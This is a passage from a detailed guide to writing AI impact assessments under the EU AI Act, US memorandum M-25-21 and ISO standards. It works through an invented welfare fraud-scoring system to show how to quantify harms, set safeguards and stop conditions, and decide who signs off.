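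ISO/IEC 42005 gives more space to benefits and harms than to any other field, and classifies them in an annex. For each harm, the author should write down who suffers it, how the system causes it, how long it lasts and what it would take to undo. "Possible impact on the right to social security: low" gives a conclusion without any of these details. It would be better to write that an honest claimant with a high score waits up to five weeks for payment, may fall behind on rent, and later recovers the missing benefit but not the late fees. The worked example in the next section covers how likely each harm is and how to score it.

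The potential impacts field in M-25-21 is easy to fill in too narrowly. Its heading covers the impacts of using AI in general, but the supporting documents it names concern privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. A delay that affects every group equally might not seem to fit any of these categories. The list in ISO/IEC 42001 would cover it, because that list includes financial consequences as well as fairness, safety, health and accessibility.

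The author should also list benefits and harms separately, without subtracting one from the other. Taxpayers gain when the agency stops a fraud, but that doesn't help a claimant who has lost a flat.

Failures need a separate entry from the harms of normal operation. B.5.3 covers predictable failures, their potential impacts and the measures taken against them. Authors often forget to state what happens to a claim when the scoring service is down. If the payment system waits for a score before paying, a weekend outage delays every claimant. It would be sufficient to state that the system pays any claim that has had no score for 24 hours, and that staff tested this before launch. A vendor's promise of 99.9% uptime covers how often the service should fail, but not how a failure affects people.

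### Oversight, safeguards and complaints

Almost every assessment will state that a human remains in the loop, but Article 27 requires a description of how the deployer implements human oversight, according to the provider's instructions for use. The description should cover who reviews the output, what they can see, how long they have and whether they can overrule the software. ISO/IEC 42001 suggests giving reviewers authority to override the software's decisions.

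Simple arithmetic often shows whether the plan is realistic. Suppose the software flags 4,000 claims a month and ten investigators each work twenty days. If a proper check takes two hours, each investigator can do four a day, or 800 a month between them. The backlog then grows by 3,200 claims a month. The agency could raise the threshold for a flag, hire staff, or stop holding payments during the check. If it does nothing, its investigators will have to cut each check to 24 minutes to keep up.

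Each safeguard should correspond to a harm in the earlier field and have an owner, a start date and some evidence that it works. "The agency will take appropriate technical and organisational measures" has none of these. For the delay, an agency might write that it will keep paying flagged claimants during the check, that the head of payments is responsible, and that every Friday staff will count any payments still on hold. If a safeguard is only planned, the author should say so, because a signatory could otherwise think it is already in place.

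Article 27 also covers what the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including its internal governance. The agency might offer emergency payments and refund late fees. HUDERIA includes a mitigation hierarchy, which puts avoiding a harm ahead of compensating people for it. It also includes an option to stop, which is worth copying into any assessment. For example, the agency could commit to switching the software off if it flags more than 60 of every 1,000 honest claims. It's much easier to agree on such a number before launch than after the agency has spent the money and announced the savings.

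M-25-21 requires timely human review and a chance to appeal negative impacts, "when appropriate", and lets an agency adapt a process it already has. But existing appeals usually start from a formal decision, and a claimant whose payment is on hold hasn't had one. An assessment that says "Claimants may use the standard appeals procedure" could therefore be accurate without giving that claimant any way to complain. The agency needs to give claimants a way to challenge the delay itself, set a deadline for answering, and send each of them a letter saying that software selected the claim.

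ISO/IEC 42001 recommends in B.8.3 a channel for users and outside parties to report adverse impacts such as unfairness. This differs from an appeal, which corrects one person's case. For example, a welfare adviser who has seen fifteen similar cases needs somewhere to report the pattern. The assessment should name the person who reads those reports.

### Reassessment dates, review comments and approval

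M-25-21 requires the assessment to include a schedule for periodic reassessment and to state what must be done after a significant modification. A good entry gives a date, the post responsible and a few numerical triggers for reassessment, such as a rise from 40 to 50 wrong flags per 1,000 in the monthly test. "The agency will review this assessment regularly" is too vague because it sets no date and makes nobody responsible.

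The independent reviewer's comments should appear in the reviewer's own words, with the team's reply to each. Under M-25-21, the reviewer identifies concerns or gaps, and the agency must include any comments in the file and share them with the person who accepts the risk. An entry of "reviewed, no concerns" is suspicious for a system that can stop people's income, though it may be honest. It helps if the reviewer also notes what they checked and how long they spent.

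The approval field must contain the approver's name and post, the date, and the version of the document they approved. Rules differ on what the signature means, as a later section explains.

### The Commission's draft template

The European Commission's draft FRIA template, open for comments until 15 January 2027, is a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1). The Commission's AI Office developed it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Its questions guide the deployer through the six items in the article:

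- the deployer's processes in which it will use the system in line with its intended purpose
- the period and frequency of use
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information
- the human oversight measures
- the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

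A draft explanatory notice accompanies it, with guidance on which deployers must do the assessment, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test it on one of their own systems. The final version will become an automated tool on the AI Act's Single Information Platform.

A common form should make assessments easier to compare. If forty benefits agencies answer the same question about complaints, an authority can quickly spot the three that have no complaints process. But an online form may also encourage short answers, especially since its purpose under the law is to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner". The tests on real systems are therefore probably more valuable than the written comments, provided the AI Office looks at the quality of the answers as well as how long they took.

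Article 27(1) has no item on expected benefits, data fitness, costs or independent review. A deployer should want most of these fields and will have to add them to its own file.

Other templates already exist. ISO/IEC 42005 includes a sample of about seven pages. Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template* has sections A to I, which the vendor says cover everything in Article 27. A deployer can draft with one of these now but will have to use the official form once that is final. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives EU-funded researchers a method that covers planning, scoping and identifying risks, then analysing and managing them. It is expert advice and creates no legal obligations.

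### Combining the document with a DPIA

A European agency with the fraud software would usually have to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as well as a FRIA. In the DPIA, it describes the processing of personal data and its purposes, judges whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people's rights, and sets out measures to address those risks.

The AI Act originally stated that the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) should "complement" the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), without explaining how. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) replaced that wording with a choice between cross-referring to the DPIA and copying from it into the FRIA. The official template must allow both.

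In practice, the easiest method is to write the shared facts once. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, opens with a common description of the project, the data, the AI system and the parties involved. It then asks whether the project needs a DPIA, a FRIA or both, and has a separate part for each. An agency could follow the same order for the fraud software:

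1. Describe the purpose, data, software, supplier and path of a claim in a common part.
2. Put the legal basis, data minimisation, storage periods, and rights such as access and correction in the DPIA.
3. Put the frequency of use, the effects on claimants and their households, human oversight, and complaints about delays in the FRIA.
4. Write each safeguard once, in a shared list, and mark which harms it addresses.

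Cross-referencing the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) takes less work than copying from it and keeps the two documents consistent. But any edit to the DPIA then also changes the FRIA, possibly without anyone noticing, so each reference should give the version and section number. The agency should also attach the DPIA when it notifies the market surveillance authority, which may not have a copy.

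The DPIA may come to dominate the FRIA. The digital rights network EDRi says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that it will watch whether cross-referencing becomes "a shortcut that narrows FRIAs to data protection risks". This worry seems justified. CECU finds that DPIAs are often minimal, with no public disclosure or participation, and a reference to a thin document adds nothing to a FRIA. Even in the Catalan template, the DPIA part runs to about forty pages and the FRIA part to five. Page counts are a crude measure, since the FRIA part consists largely of risk tables that a team can reuse for each risk, but a tired author will probably still give more thought to the DPIA part.

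To test for the problem, a reviewer can cover up everything in the FRIA that comes from the DPIA and read what is left. In the fraud case, the remaining text should still describe the five-week delay, because an agency could hold accurate data on a lawful basis, store it securely, delete it on time, and still leave an honest family without money for food.

The DPIA format is changing too. Reed Smith's *One template to rule them all* (2026) describes the first harmonised DPIA template, which the European Data Protection Board published in draft on 14 April 2026. The draft has set fields for the main elements of a DPIA, and the consultation ran until 9 June, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (2026). An agency that starts a combined document now should number its shared facts carefully, because it may have to move them into two official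 forms.

Outside Europe, the same approach is less formal. Under M-25-21, agencies refer to their privacy impact assessments where relevant. ISO/IEC 42001 advises organisations to check whether a specialist assessment, such as one on privacy, covers the AI aspects well enough before relying on it.

### When a supplier withholds details

The data and model fields are hard to fill in for an agency that buys its software. The vendor may refuse to describe the model because competitors could copy it or fraudsters could learn how to avoid being flagged, which is a reasonable concern. The agency still has to fill in the fields, and can use several kinds of evidence to do so.

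#### The supplier's documents

A European deployer has a fairly good claim to basic information. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that cover, for example, the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and known circumstances that may create risks. Under Article 27(2), a deployer may in similar cases rely on an earlier fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) or an impact assessment by the provider.

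How much an existing document helps depends on how similar the cases are. If another agency uses the same software but keeps paying people during the check, its assessment will be of little use in judging the harm from delays. The author should therefore name the document, its date and the exact fact taken from it, and explain why that fact holds in the new setting, rather than just writing "See vendor documentation".

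ISO/IEC 42001 recommends making sure that suppliers deliver adequate documentation, including usage instructions, technical assumptions about how the customer will run the system, limits such as acceptable error rates, and functions for monitoring the system. Requesting this documentation before signing a contract would show whether the supplier can provide it.

When an organisation turns a supplier's system into a high-risk one and so becomes a provider itself, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Under the Council of the EU's text, this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Sellers of general-purpose assistants have an obvious reason to include such a clause, so a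 benefits agency should check for one before letting its assistant suspend claims.

#### Tests without access to the model

Under M-25-21, an agency that can't see the code, model or data can test the system by methods such as querying the service or giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results.

If the agency can query the software, it could run 1,000 old claims from people whom investigators had cleared and count how many are flagged. It could also submit pairs of claims that differ in one detail, such as the postcode, and see whether the score changes. If the software flags 40 of the 1,000 honest claims, the sample rate is 4% and the true rate is probably between 3% and 5%. The estimate is less certain for small groups. If the sample has only 50 seasonal workers and the software flags 2, the sample rate is also 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 13%.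 The assessment should include the size of each group, or readers will take the two 4% figures as equally reliable.

A test provides weaker evidence if the agency gives the data to the vendor, because the vendor then controls the test. The agency can withhold the correct answers and rerun part of the sample through the live service. It should also stop the vendor from training on the test claims, because the software would then do unusually well on the same claims next year. Vought recommends contract terms that prevent vendors from using agency data to improve their commercial products without express permission. These terms are mainly meant to protect the data, but they would also protect the test.

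Neither method reveals where the training data came from or how the software would treat a kind of claim that isn't in the sample.

#### Contract terms

An agency has the most influence over a vendor before the contract is signed. The contract should give the agency the documents listed above, permission to test the system, access to logs and notice of updates. ISO/IEC 42001 also advises an organisation to require corrective action from a supplier whose system doesn't perform as intended or has impacts that conflict with the organisation's approach to responsible AI. Unless the contract requires this, the vendor can say that the software meets its specification and charge for the repair.

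The assessment should quote the relevant contract terms with their clause numbers. It should also record every party in the system's life cycle and its responsibilities, as ISO/IEC 42001 recommends. If the fraud vendor rents its model from another company, the benefits agency's right to notice of updates may cover only the vendor's part of the system.

#### Unknowns

Some questions will remain without an answer, and the author should write that down. An entry for the fraud software might read:

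> We do not know whether the training data included seasonal workers. The vendor refused to tell us on 3 March, citing trade secrets. The system may wrongly flag these workers more often, so staff will process their claims without a score until we have tested 500 of them. The head of claims is responsible for this issue, and the next review is on 1 June.

This answer is sufficient even though the main fact is missing, because a reader can see what the agency asked, who might be harmed, and what staff will do in the meantime. Writing "not applicable" or "information held by vendor" would hide the gap, though an author with a deadline will be tempted to do so. If an unknown concerns a severe harm and the agency can neither test for it nor protect people from it, the author should recommend against deployment in the entry.

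## Measuring and recording the impacts: a worked example

In this example, a fictional benefits agency uses software to flag claims that may be fraudulent. All the figures are invented. The agency receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 80,000 come from group A and 20,000 from group B, which consists of people with irregular pay. About 2% of the claims in each group are fraudulent, and the software flags 80% of all fraudulent claims. It also flags 4% of the honest claims from group A and 9% of those from group B.

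### From percentages to people

A signatory can't judge a harm from error rates alone, so the author should first turn them into numbers of people.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent claims (2%) | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged (80%) | 1,280 | 320 | 1,600 |
| Honest claims | 78,400 | 19,600 | 98,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 3,136 (4%) | 1,764 (9%) | 4,900 (5%) |
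| All flags | 4,416 | 2,084 | 6,500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 29% | 15% | 25% |

Three out of four flagged claimants are honest, even though the software passes 95% of honest claims. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more flags than all the fraud does.

The same software can look far better in a test where fraud is more common than in practice. If a supplier tried it on 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 honest claims, it would flag about 800 of the first and 50 of the second, and 94% of its flags would be correct. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes a similar mismatch in real data. More than half of the cases in the city's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", while its staff had flagged only about 7%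 of welfare applicants. An author should therefore recalculate the share of correct flags using the fraud rate the agency actually faces.

The author also has to choose how to compare the groups. In the invented case, group B does worse on every common measure. In Amsterdam, the group that did worse depended on the measure. The city's first model flagged 44% of innocent non-Dutch applicants and 26% of innocent Dutch applicants. But 40% of the Dutch applicants it flagged were innocent, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. When the true rate of wrongdoing differs between groups, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen another. Amsterdam chose to equalise the percentage of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. For a delayed payment, the most useful figure is probably the percentage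 of honest people in each group who are flagged (4% and 9% in the invented case). The assessment should give the reason for the choice of measure.

### From flags to days without money

Suppose a wrong flag delays payment by 21 days on average, and by five weeks in the worst cases. The 4,900 honest claimants then wait a total of 102,900 days. If the agency limits the delay to five days and then pays the claim even if the investigator has not finished, the total falls to at most 24,500 days.

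The limit cuts the waiting by about three quarters but leaves the gap between the groups unchanged. Group B makes 20% of the honest claims but gets 36% of the wrong flags, so an honest person in group B is still 2.25 times as likely to be stopped. Under the limit, the agency will also pay some fraudulent claims on day five and then have to recover the money.

An assessment should give the longest delays as well as the median. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. DWP's published fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives a median delay of one day for requests that the model referred and staff then approved. Even with a median that short, some people could have waited for weeks.

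### Rating severity and likelihood

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), non-binding guidance from an intergovernmental human rights organisation, rates each harm on four variables. *Scale* is how serious the harm is for the person. *Scope* is how many people it affects and for how long, including what proportion of a particular group. *Reversibility* is how far anyone can restore those people to their earlier situation. These three together make up *severity*. The fourth variable, *probability*, gets a separate rating. (The word "scale" is confusing here, because many people would use it for the number affected.)

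Suppose half of the wrongly flagged claimants pay a bank charge because their money is late, and 1% of them lose their home. Before any safeguard, the ratings might look like this:

| Harm to honest claimants | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank charge | Low | 2,450 people a year | Full, if the agency refunds it | 2.5% |
| Loss of home | Very high | 49 people a year, plus their households | Poor | 0.05% |

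Many organisations would now score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply them. Say a likelihood below 0.1% scores 1, from 0.1% scores 2, from 1% scores 3, from 10% scores 4 and from 50% scores 5. A bank charge with a severity of 2 and a likelihood score of 3 gets 6. Losing a home, with a severity of 5 and a likelihood score of 1, gets 5, so the agency would deal with bank charges before homelessness.

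The score also depends on which group the author uses to calculate the likelihood. The 49 people who lose their homes are 0.05% of honest claimants, which gives a score of 5, but 1% of those wrongly flagged, which gives 15. If all 49 come from a group of 490 who were already behind on rent, the likelihood is 10% and the score is 20. The harm is the same in all three cases, so an author who wants a low score can get one by choosing the largest group, without writing anything false.

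Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking" in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but doesn't explain how to combine them, and "probability" is ambiguous until someone specifies the event. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach. HUDERIA lets its users choose the method, but suggests they consider grave effects on a few people as well as mild effects on many.

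A sensible rule is to rate severity first and refer every very severe harm to the signatory, however unlikely. The organisation can then use likelihood to help decide how much to spend on preventing each harm. If its form requires a single score, the author should print the separate ratings next to that score.

### Comparing the software with the alternatives

Some honest people would wait even without the software. Suppose the agency now checks 2,000 claims a year at random. In the table, we assume that investigators recognise every fraud they look at and that the five-day limit applies to every option.

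| Option | Frauds found | Honest claimants delayed | Of whom in group B | Maximum days of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random checks (existing process) | 40 | 1,960 | 392 | 9,800 |
| 6,500 random checks | 130 | 6,370 | 1,274 | 31,850 |
| Software with 6,500 flags | 1,600 | 4,900 | 1,764 | 24,500 |

Compared with what the agency does today, the software finds 1,560 more frauds and delays 2,940 more honest people. The number delayed doubles in group A and rises four and a half times in group B. A supplier would instead compare the software with 6,500 random checks, which nobody had proposed. On that comparison, it finds twelve times as much fraud and delays fewer honest people.

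The five-day limit would work just as well with random checks, so the agency shouldn't count the fall from 102,900 days to 24,500 as a benefit of using AI. The Council of Europe's "zero questions" for this stage cover whether existing processes would solve the problem better and how much risk the AI adds to them. Alternatively, the agency could keep paying people while investigators check their claims, which would remove the delay. If the agency rejects that because it seldom recovers money from fraudsters, the assessment should give the recovery rate.

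The old process also needs a breakdown by group, because human selection can be unfair to different groups than the model is. Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's old process wrongly investigated women more often than men, while the first model was most biased against people with a migration background.

The invented software is also unusually good, with flags that are correct about twelve times as often as random picks. DWP found its live model 2.9 times as effective as a random sample. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the highest possible ratio depends on how common fraud is. But if the invented software had a ratio of only 2.9, its 6,500 flags would include about 377 frauds and more than 6,100 honest people. An author should work out a pessimistic case like this before relying on a supplier's figures.

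### Recording sources and uncertainty

Every number in the assessment needs a source and, where possible, a range. The ranges below are 95% intervals, meaning that about 95 of every 100 samples would give a range that contains the true rate.

| Figure | Source | Range or main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of claims are fraudulent | 40 frauds in last year's 2,000 random checks | 1.5% to 2.7% |
| Software flags 80% of fraud | 160 of 200 frauds proved in the past five years | 74% to 85%, with no data on frauds nobody noticed |
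| Wrong flags in group A, 4% | 80 of 2,000 claims that investigators had cleared | 3.2% to 5.0% |
| Wrong flags in group B, 9% | 45 of 500 cleared claims | 6.8% to 11.8% |
| 21-day delay | Payment records from the random checks | Likely to grow, because the software triggers over three times as many checks |
| 1% of those delayed lose their home | 2 of 200 people interviewed after a random check | 0.1% to 3.6% |

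With these samples, the number of honest people flagged could plausibly be from 4,100 to 5,700 a year, and the number who lose their home could be from 6 to 175. The second range is very wide, but it is better to show it than to print only "49", which would look like an exact count.

The table also shows that the assumed fraud rate for group B is weakly supported. The random checks covered only 400 of the group's claims and found 8 frauds, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 4%. At 4%, about 27% of the flags in group B would be correct, almost the same share as in group A. An honest person in group B would still face a 9% chance of a wrong flag, so this part of the finding doesn't depend on the assumed rate.

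Some figures will be missing. DWP measured only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions. An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, also covered disability and marital status and found disparities there, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. An author without data on disability should write "not measured".

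Leaving a characteristic such as nationality out of the model doesn't rule out unequal results. IMA (2026), a report from the UK body that monitors the rights of EU citizens after Brexit, accepts DWP's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Yet DWP's figures show that the model was 2.27 times as likely to refer non-UK nationals as UK nationals, and that staff rejected about the same proportion of referred requests from each group. Other inputs can vary with nationality, so the assessment has to measure the results as well as list the inputs.

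Even good test results only predict how a system will behave in use. Before its pilot, the City of Amsterdam wrote in the official Dutch algorithm register that its model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city had reweighted the training data, which removed most of the bias against people with a migration background in tests. But in the live pilot from June to August 2023, Lighthouse Reports found that the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

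Accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was barely better than the old process at finding applications worth investigating. According to the project overview on Openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform, the model appeared to perform better and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Neither account confirms the claim in the register. An assessment should therefore give the date of its test figures and state when live results will replace them.

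### Harms that resist counting

A person wrongly suspected of fraud is harmed even if the money arrives the next day. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, distinguish material harms, such as financial loss, from immaterial ones, including harm to dignity and autonomy. They also note that people see the same risk differently. An official may consider a request for bank statements routine while the claimant finds it humiliating.

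Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authorities asked parents to prove that they were entitled to childcare benefits. Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer. In Kersing's doctoral thesis (2026), Ceylan describes Dutch social assistance and compares benefits to a trap: "You come out more damaged than how you entered."

A score such as "dignity: 3" would add nothing to these accounts. The author should describe what happens to the person, report what claimants said about it, and measure whatever related facts can be measured. For the invented agency, those measures could be the number of honest people who get a letter about suspected fraud (4,900), how many of those letters explain the reason, and how long staff take to answer a question.

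To check for a chilling effect, where people are afraid to claim, the agency could track unfinished applications and ask welfare advisers whether clients have stopped applying. If claims from group B fell by 10% after the launch while those from group A stayed level, that would be a warning sign, but not proof, because some of the missing claimants might be fraudsters or might have found steady work. The agency should record that it doesn't know the size of the effect and will review these indicators every quarter.

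### Consulting the people affected

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out a detailed method for consultation. The institute, a British research organisation, designed it for companies and researchers seeking access to a planned National Health Service database of medical images. It works in five stages:

1. Recruit a paid panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public with varied backgrounds, health conditions and access to care.
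2. Give them a two-hour introduction to algorithms and the assessment process.
3. Hold a three-hour workshop on each system with 8 to 12 of them. The developers explain the system in plain English, then mostly listen while participants identify possible harms, group them and vote on priorities by placing dots next to them.
4. Have the developers write a plan to deal with those harms.
5. Give the panel two to four weeks to comment on the plan, including on whether the project should go ahead at all, and pass the comments to the committee that decides.

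The institute's estimates for recruitment, administration and payments to participants add up to between £18,800 and £27,700 for a panel that reviews five systems, not counting staff time or venues. This is probably a little high, because it includes payments to all 30 people for all five workshops, although no more than 12 attend each one. An agency that is about to stop thousands of people's income should be able to afford this.

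The institute based the design on existing research, 20 expert interviews and documents from the health service. It described such assessments as largely untested in the public sector. The method is well thought out, but the study doesn't show that using it leads to safer systems.

Dot-voting, like a multiplied score, can hide severe harm to a few people. If eleven claimants have three dots each and only one of them risks eviction, eviction might get one dot out of 33. The facilitator should ask separately for any harm that would be disastrous for even one participant, and record it regardless of the vote.

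What participants said matters more than the fact that they came. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), an article about Amsterdam's model, is summarised in a university listing with the remark that a citizen council "provided valuable input". A signatory who read only that couldn't tell whether the council had supported the model or opposed it. The invented agency's record is more useful:

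> Eleven claimants attended on 12 February, six of them from group B. Eight said the phrase "suspected irregularity" made them feel accused, so we have removed it. Two said five days was too long if rent was due, so we will make emergency payments within 24 hours. Four asked us not to score group B until we understand the gap. We have not agreed to this, and they still object.

### The finished entry

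A stop condition needs a number that the agency can check. About 1,633 honest people in group B claim each month, and at a 9% error rate the software would flag 147 of them. The monthly count would usually vary by chance between about 124 and 170, so a count above 180, or 11%, would suggest a real problem. The test range went up to 11.8%, so the system might reach the limit soon after launch. If it does, it should stop, because nobody had agreed to an error rate that high.

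The agency should also decide in advance what stopping involves. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of how the system works, provides for retraining if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. When the 2025 assessment found disparities, DWP decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime. That may be defensible where the usual delay is one day, but retraining doesn't help people the old version flags before the new one is ready. Amsterdam went further and shelved its model in November 2023.

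| Part | Entry for the invented agency |
|---|---|
| Impact | The software will wrongly stop payment to about 4,900 honest claimants a year (range 4,100 to 5,700), 1,764 of them in group B. Honest people in group B are 2.25 times as likely to be stopped. Without a time limit they would wait 21 days on average, and about 49 (range 6 to 175) could lose their home. |
| Evidence | Test on 2,500 cleared claims, interviews with 200 people delayed by random checks, and a workshop with 11 claimants. The existing process delays 1,960 honest people and finds 40 frauds a year. The software should find about 1,600. |
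| Safeguard | The payment system releases the money on day five, and staff make emergency payments within 24 hours. The head of payments is responsible for both. Staff tested the release on 3 March. |
| Residual risk | About 4,900 honest people a year will still wait up to five days, or 24,500 days in total. The gap between groups remains. Some people may still lose their home, and we can't estimate how many. |
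| Open question | We don't know why the software flags group B more often. The supplier will test a version that ignores monthly changes in pay by 1 May. We have not measured effects by disability or ethnicity. |
| Stop condition | We will return to random checks if the software flags more than 11% of honest claimants in group B in any month, if more than 1% of held payments miss the five-day limit, or if any honest claimant loses a home because of a flag. |

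The signatory could accept this entry, refuse it, or accept part of it. For every fraud it finds, the software stops about two and a half honest people in group A and five and a half in group B. The signatory might therefore approve the software for group A and keep random checks for group B until the supplier has explained the gap. The agency would miss most of the 320 frauds a year that the software would have found in group B, but more than a thousand honest people would get their money on time.

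## What existing rules say about who signs

Whether anyone has to sign the invented agency's finished entry depends on the rules it works under. In a US federal agency, someone must sign to accept the risk. In a European agency, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to sign the assessment. An agency that follows ISO/IEC 42001 needs managers' approval, though not necessarily for the impact assessment.

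The signatures also mean different things. An official may sign to confirm that a document is complete, to swear that it is true, to let the system operate or to accept the harm that remains. An official can truthfully swear that an assessment is accurate even if the system should not have been launched.

### Approval without a named signatory

Clause 6.1.4 of the Bureau of Indian Standards' text of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment but includes no approval step and names no signatory.

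The approval requirement is instead in clause 6.1.3, on treating risks, under which "the designated management" must approve the organisation's risk treatment plan and its acceptance of the residual risks. The standard doesn't define that phrase. Clause 5.3 makes top management responsible for assigning roles and authorities, so presumably top management decides who the designated managers are. In the benefits agency, they could be the chief executive, the head of claims or a committee.

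These managers can do everything clause 6.1.3 requires without opening the impact assessment. They might see only a line in the risk register such as "Delayed payments to some claimants: medium risk, five-day limit in place". A manager could accept that risk in good faith and never learn that some claimants may still lose their homes, or that the agency couldn't estimate how many.

Clause 7.5.2 comes closer to requiring approval of the assessment itself. When an organisation creates or updates documented information (ISO's term for the documents and records it must control), it has to ensure appropriate "review and approval for suitability and adequacy". The results of an impact assessment are documented information, so somebody should approve them. But the approver judges the document rather than the system, so a clear and complete assessment of a terrible system would be adequate. The word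 "appropriate" lets the organisation decide how formal the approval is, and the clause doesn't mention a signature.

The annexes add more detail but less obligation:

- Control A.3.2 covers defining and allocating AI roles. Its guidance lists impact assessments among the areas that "can require" defined responsibilities.
- According to B.5.2, the organisation's procedures should cover who performs the assessment and how the organisation can use it, for example whether it can trigger reviews and approvals.
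- B.6.1.3 lists "approvals and sign-offs necessary at various stages" among the things to consider when designing a development process.
- B.6.2.5 suggests that the requirements for release can include management sign-offs.

An organisation may leave out an Annex A control if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability, and it doesn't have to justify ignoring the guidance in Annex B. It could therefore conform to the standard without anyone signing an impact assessment. The simplest fix is an internal rule requiring the designated managers to read and sign the impact assessment before they accept the residual risk.

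ISO/IEC 42005 covers responsibilities in clause 5.6 and the approval process in clause 5.11. In the final draft, the responsibilities an organisation can assign include setting the scope of the assessment, providing resources, liaising with people such as lawyers and labour representatives, and "establishing approvals process and escalations". The person who designs the approval process therefore need not be the one who approves. When it assigns these responsibilities, the organisation should consider each person's experience and competence, the relevance of their role, and their access to the information they need.

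Access to information is easy to overlook. A director with plenty of authority may still be unable to judge the harm if they receive only a two-page summary.

### Accepting the risk

M-25-21 is much more explicit about who signs. The last two items in its list of contents for an impact assessment are the results of an independent review and a signature from "the individual accepting the risk". It doesn't specify who writes the assessment.

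The agency must give the signatory the reviewer's comments at the time of the decision, so a project team can't file the criticism elsewhere and show the signatory a document that omits it. If the reviewer writes that honest people in group B are 2.25 times as likely to have their payments stopped, the signatory can't later claim not to have known.

The reviewer's position is otherwise rather weak. Vought requires only that the reviewer work in the agency and have had no part in the development, so a close colleague who reports to the same manager as the developers could qualify. The reviewer doesn't have to sign and can't block deployment, and the signatory doesn't have to answer the comments. An agency can add these protections itself, since its chief AI officer is responsible for setting up the review process.

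The memorandum leaves the choice of signatory to the agency. Agencies must enable "trained and accountable" officials at the lowest appropriate level to accept risk, and two footnotes encourage them to choose officials who are accountable for the mission outcome of the use. For the fraud software, that probably means whoever runs the benefit programme rather than the head of IT, because the programme head is responsible for claimants getting the right money on time.

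The two pieces of advice can conflict. A team leader in the fraud unit may be the most junior official with authority over the software, but is accountable for catching fraud, not for honest claimants missing their rent. The word "appropriate" lets an agency choose someone more senior.

Federal information systems also need an authorisation, which mostly concerns security and privacy, but under M-25-21 the process for accepting AI risk is separate. An official who has signed the authorisation for the fraud software to run on the agency's network has not thereby accepted the risk to claimants.

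The memorandum gives no form of words for the signature. An agency should therefore write one, because a bare name under a forty-page document could mean "I accept these risks" or "I have received this". For the fraud software it might read:

> I have read version 3 of this assessment and the reviewer's comments. I accept that about 4,900 honest claimants a year will wait up to five days for payment, and that some may still lose their home. I will stop the software if it reaches any of the limits in the stop condition.

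#### Waivers

An agency's chief AI officer may also waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular AI application or component. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment specific to that system and its context, that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or unacceptably impede critical agency operations.

The waiver power is broad. The impact assessment is one of the minimum practices, so the memorandum, read literally, would let a chief AI officer waive it, along with the reviewer and signature. The grounds for a waiver are narrow, though. An agency that had managed for years with random checks could hardly argue that waiting three weeks for a reviewer would cripple its operations.

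The chief AI officer can't delegate responsibility for waivers, must certify each year that every waiver is still valid, and may revoke a waiver at any time. The agency has to report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days, with its scope, justification and evidence, and publish a summary where law and policy allow. The ban on delegation applies only to the paragraph on waivers, and the certification that lets a pilot go ahead without the minimum practices is in a different paragraph, so an agency could plausibly let a deputy sign that certification.

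A waiver gets more outside scrutiny than an ordinary risk acceptance. The memorandum doesn't require an agency to publish the signed assessment or send it to anyone, although OMB can ask the agency to report on how it follows the practices. An official who accepts a severe risk may therefore get less scrutiny than a chief AI officer who waives a training requirement.

### Permission to operate

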